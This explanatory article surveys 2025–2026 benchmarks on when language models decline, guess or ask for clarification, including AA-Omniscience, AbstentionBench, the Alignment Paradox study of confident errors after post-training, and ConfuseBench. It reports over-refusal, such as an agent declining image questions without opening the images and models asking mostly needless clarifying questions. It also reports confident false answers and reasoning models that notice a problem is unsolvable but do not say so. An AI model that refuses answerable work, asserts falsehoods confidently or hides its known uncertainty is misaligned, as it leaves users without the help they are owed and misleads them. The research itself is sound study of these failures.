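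If the penalty for each wrong answer were three points instead of one, Fable's score would drop to 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. Carbon would then have the higher score if its accuracy is above about 49%.

A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of a model's ability. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model ability and gives accuracy twice the weight, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

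### What changed in a year

Only three models, Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero in November 2025, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The table shows results for four models from that test. All figures are percentages except the net scores, and some are calculated from the others with the formulas above.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
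|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64 | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 81 | −10 |

Haiku had a better net score than GPT-5 with less than half as many correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's. Its score and accuracy imply that about 53% of its answers were correct and 40% were wrong, so it gave wrong answers to more than four-fifths of the questions it did not get right.

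The top net score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, and the real improvement is probably larger because the test became harder. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026 with 3,000 questions, leaves out those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Training on the published questions does not seem to explain the rise, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

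Most of the gain in the top scores came from models knowing more. Fable's accuracy is more than double that of Claude 4.1 Opus and its hallucination rate is no lower, though the two models faced different questions. Google's models instead began guessing less. Gemini 4 Argon also has a hallucination rate of 4%, so within a year Google went from a model that nearly always guessed to models that almost never do.

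### Do models decline the right questions?

AA-Omniscience cannot show whether a model could have answered the questions it declined. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, which made abstaining the only correct choice. The table shows results for four of the models, in per cent. The last column is approximate because it was worked out from the combined scores.

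| Model | Declined, right answer present | Declined, right answer removed | Correct, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 56 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 58 |

Astra's frequent refusals help its score if each wrong answer loses a point. When the right answer was among the options, Astra chose a wrong one only about 3% of the time, compared with 42% for Sol, so it would score about 31 points per hundred questions against Sol's 15. However, Astra often still chose an answer after the right one was removed. It had been answering 34% of questions correctly, so its refusals should have risen by at least 34 percentage points, but they rose by 11. The average rise across all eight models was 5 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable.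 Language models wrote and checked these questions without any review by Arctic scientists, so some of the "right" answers may be wrong.

Some refusals happen because the model stops looking for evidence too early. *EarthRecord* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents used tools to answer questions about satellite images. On 73 questions that called for recognising something, GPT-6 Astra declined in 38.8% of its runs, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. "Insufficient evidence" was the wrong reply to those 12 questions, because an agent could find the evidence by looking for it.

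### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds, along with answerable questions for comparison.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? |
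| Stale | What is the current audience score of a television series? |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma on which people disagree |
| Underspecified context | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? (no weight given) |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss a basketball tournament? (no team named) |

AbstentionBench counts a response as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know, corrects a false premise, adds a clear caveat or asks what the user means. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

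AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, and the version with 405 billion abstained on 68%. Training for reasoning made a large difference in two cases. The table gives the percentages for each reasoning model and the model its developers started from.

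| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 trained to reason) | 80 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 trained to reason) | 81 | 46 |

The average loss is 24 percentage points (written as "24%" in the paper). The loss also occurred in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. When the researchers deleted the information needed to solve a mathematics problem, the reasoning models often invented it. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy, while its abstention fell or stayed the same.

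The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar result, that reasoning models internally detect that a problem cannot be solved but do not say so. If so, the problem is how these models have learned to respond to uncertainty. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped, raising abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models with little increase in needless refusals.

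Other comparisons show much smaller effects. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. In Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on Llama 3.1, the final stage of reinforcement learning lowered abstention by one or two percentage points. Fan and colleagues found in HalluHard that GPT-5.2 declined more often when it could reason first. There is therefore good evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention in two open models, but it is doubtful that it does so in general.

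All 20 models are also old. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses AbstentionBench too, but on Qwen3-4B, a small model whose prompt states how much credit it gets for declining. The Arctic test is better evidence about 2026 models. All eight of its models ran at high reasoning effort, and they declined from 0% to 63% of the questions whose options included a right answer, so reasoning alone does not determine how often a model declines.

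### How later training produces confident errors

A developer can make a system decline whenever the model's token probabilities are low. This works only if wrong answers have lower probabilities than right ones, and post-training, the training that follows pretraining, makes that less true. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models before and after post-training, using 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It measured confidence by the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For a two-token name with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, that is √0.72, or about 0.85. It counted a wrong answer with a mean of at least 0.95 as a confident error.

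The last two columns below follow from the paper's counts.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share of confident answers that were wrong, before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

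Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of that increase occurred because the models became more confident overall, including in their correct answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by a factor of three to ten, which matters more to someone who uses confidence to filter answers.

Confident errors clearly increased, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. In another table in the same paper, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 92 to 924, which is a tenfold increase rather than a 35-fold one. The researchers also attribute most of the effect to the changed weights rather than to the chat format in which the trained models receive questions, but their counts don't support this for every model. When they removed the chat format, about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for an earlier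 Llama model.

Tülu 3 allows a comparison with AbstentionBench, because both groups tested its 8-billion-parameter version at each stage. Confident errors rose from 63 in the pretrained model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning. Yet preference training also raised abstention on AbstentionBench from 43% to 53%. The model got better at noticing that a question had no answer while becoming more confident in false answers about facts it had not learned. (Some of Tülu's training data resembled part of AbstentionBench, which may have inflated the first result.)

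### The correct answers lost by suppressing doubtful ones

Huang and colleagues then tried to remove the confident errors without retraining. They tested this on an equal mix of confident errors and confident correct answers. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of errors removed and the second is the percentage of correct answers kept.

| Model | Prompt to admit doubt | Model reviews its answer | Entropy threshold | Threshold tuned to keep 97% |
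|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 / 97.2 | 6.8 / 99.2 | 42.0 / 83.5 | 8.3 / 97.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.8 / 65.2 | 6.0 / 99.3 | 28.2 / 88.5 | 7.7 / 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 / 98.7 | 13.4 / 93.6 | 60.1 / 67.1 | 7.4 / 98.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 18.3 / 92.0 | 99.5 / 1.9 | 65.1 / 53.5 | 4.8 / 99.0 |

No method removed many errors while keeping nearly all the correct answers. When asked to review its answers, Tülu withdrew almost all of them, whether right or wrong. The small gains in the last column are overstated, because up to 3.7% of the errors disappeared when the researchers just ran the models again. A summary table elsewhere in the paper assigns some of these figures to a different model, so single cells may be wrong, but the trade-off between removing errors and keeping correct answers appears in all four models.

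The same trade-off holds for the natural mix of right and wrong answers. Of every 100 confident answers from Mistral, 74.6 were right. Declining the 20 with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the remaining 80 to 77.7%, or about 62 right answers. The system therefore gave up about 12 right answers to avoid about 8 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

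Sampling several answers and comparing them doesn't help much either, because the models repeated the same false answer in about 68% of cases.

The researchers' proposed remedy changes preference training. In the usual method, DPO, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The push never quite stops, however wide the gap becomes, even if the model has no knowledge of which answer is true. Their version stops it at a cap of

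3.8 · e^(−H / ln V)

where H is the original model's entropy over its first token and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The cap is 3.8 when the original model was certain and about 1.4 when it was as uncertain as possible. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After a single pass the difference was only 39 errors, so developers who train briefly would gain little.

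### When a model should ask

A clarifying question is often the most useful response to an ambiguous request. But a model asked for the capital of Georgia can name both Tbilisi and Atlanta instead. It needs to ask when a request has too many possible meanings to cover, as with the unnamed basketball team.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, tested whether models can tell when to ask. In each of the 650 cases in their benchmark, ConfuseBench, the model must choose whether it needs a clarification from the user, more documents, or step-by-step reasoning. Always asking for clarification would be right in 38% of the cases. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly in 55%, GPT-4o in 49%, and Llama 3 70B in 41%.

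The models asked users for clarification far too often. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous requests but only 19% of the cases that needed documents, and about six in ten of its questions were unnecessary. In one example, a user wants the best yoga class in New York, but the search has returned pages about London. The model should search again, but it may instead ask whether the user means London. Models also rarely chose reasoning, which would have meant attributing the difficulty to themselves.

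Liu and colleagues improved the choice by having the model write its follow-up question first and then examining that question.

1. If an answer to the follow-up would also answer the original request, the model has only rephrased it and should reason in steps.
2. Otherwise, the system gives the model a made-up answer to the follow-up and asks for a different one.
3. If the model can offer another plausible answer, only the user can settle the matter, so it asks.
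4. If the model just repeats the made-up answer, the follow-up probably concerns a fact, so it searches.

For "Which city are you referring to?", a model given the made-up answer "New York" can easily suggest "London", so it should ask the user. The system uses this test only when two simpler judgements disagree. The test could go wrong when the model's knowledge is outdated. A model told that Andy Burnham is prime minister might offer "Keir Starmer" as an alternative, and the system would then ask the user something it should look up.

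With this method, GPT-4o chose correctly in 61% of cases, up from 49%, and the average gain across six models was 9 points. Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write better follow-up questions by rewarding those that led to a correct final answer. When GPT-4o made the choice, its accuracy was 54% with the untrained model's questions and 61% with the trained model's, the same as with GPT-4o's own questions. *EARS* (2026) describes a related method, Abstain-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decline underspecified requests and follow up with a clarification.

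The gains require several extra model calls per request. ConfuseBench also does not measure the main burden on users, because GPT-4o played the user and always replied. A real person may lose patience or leave, especially when more than half of the questions are unnecessary.
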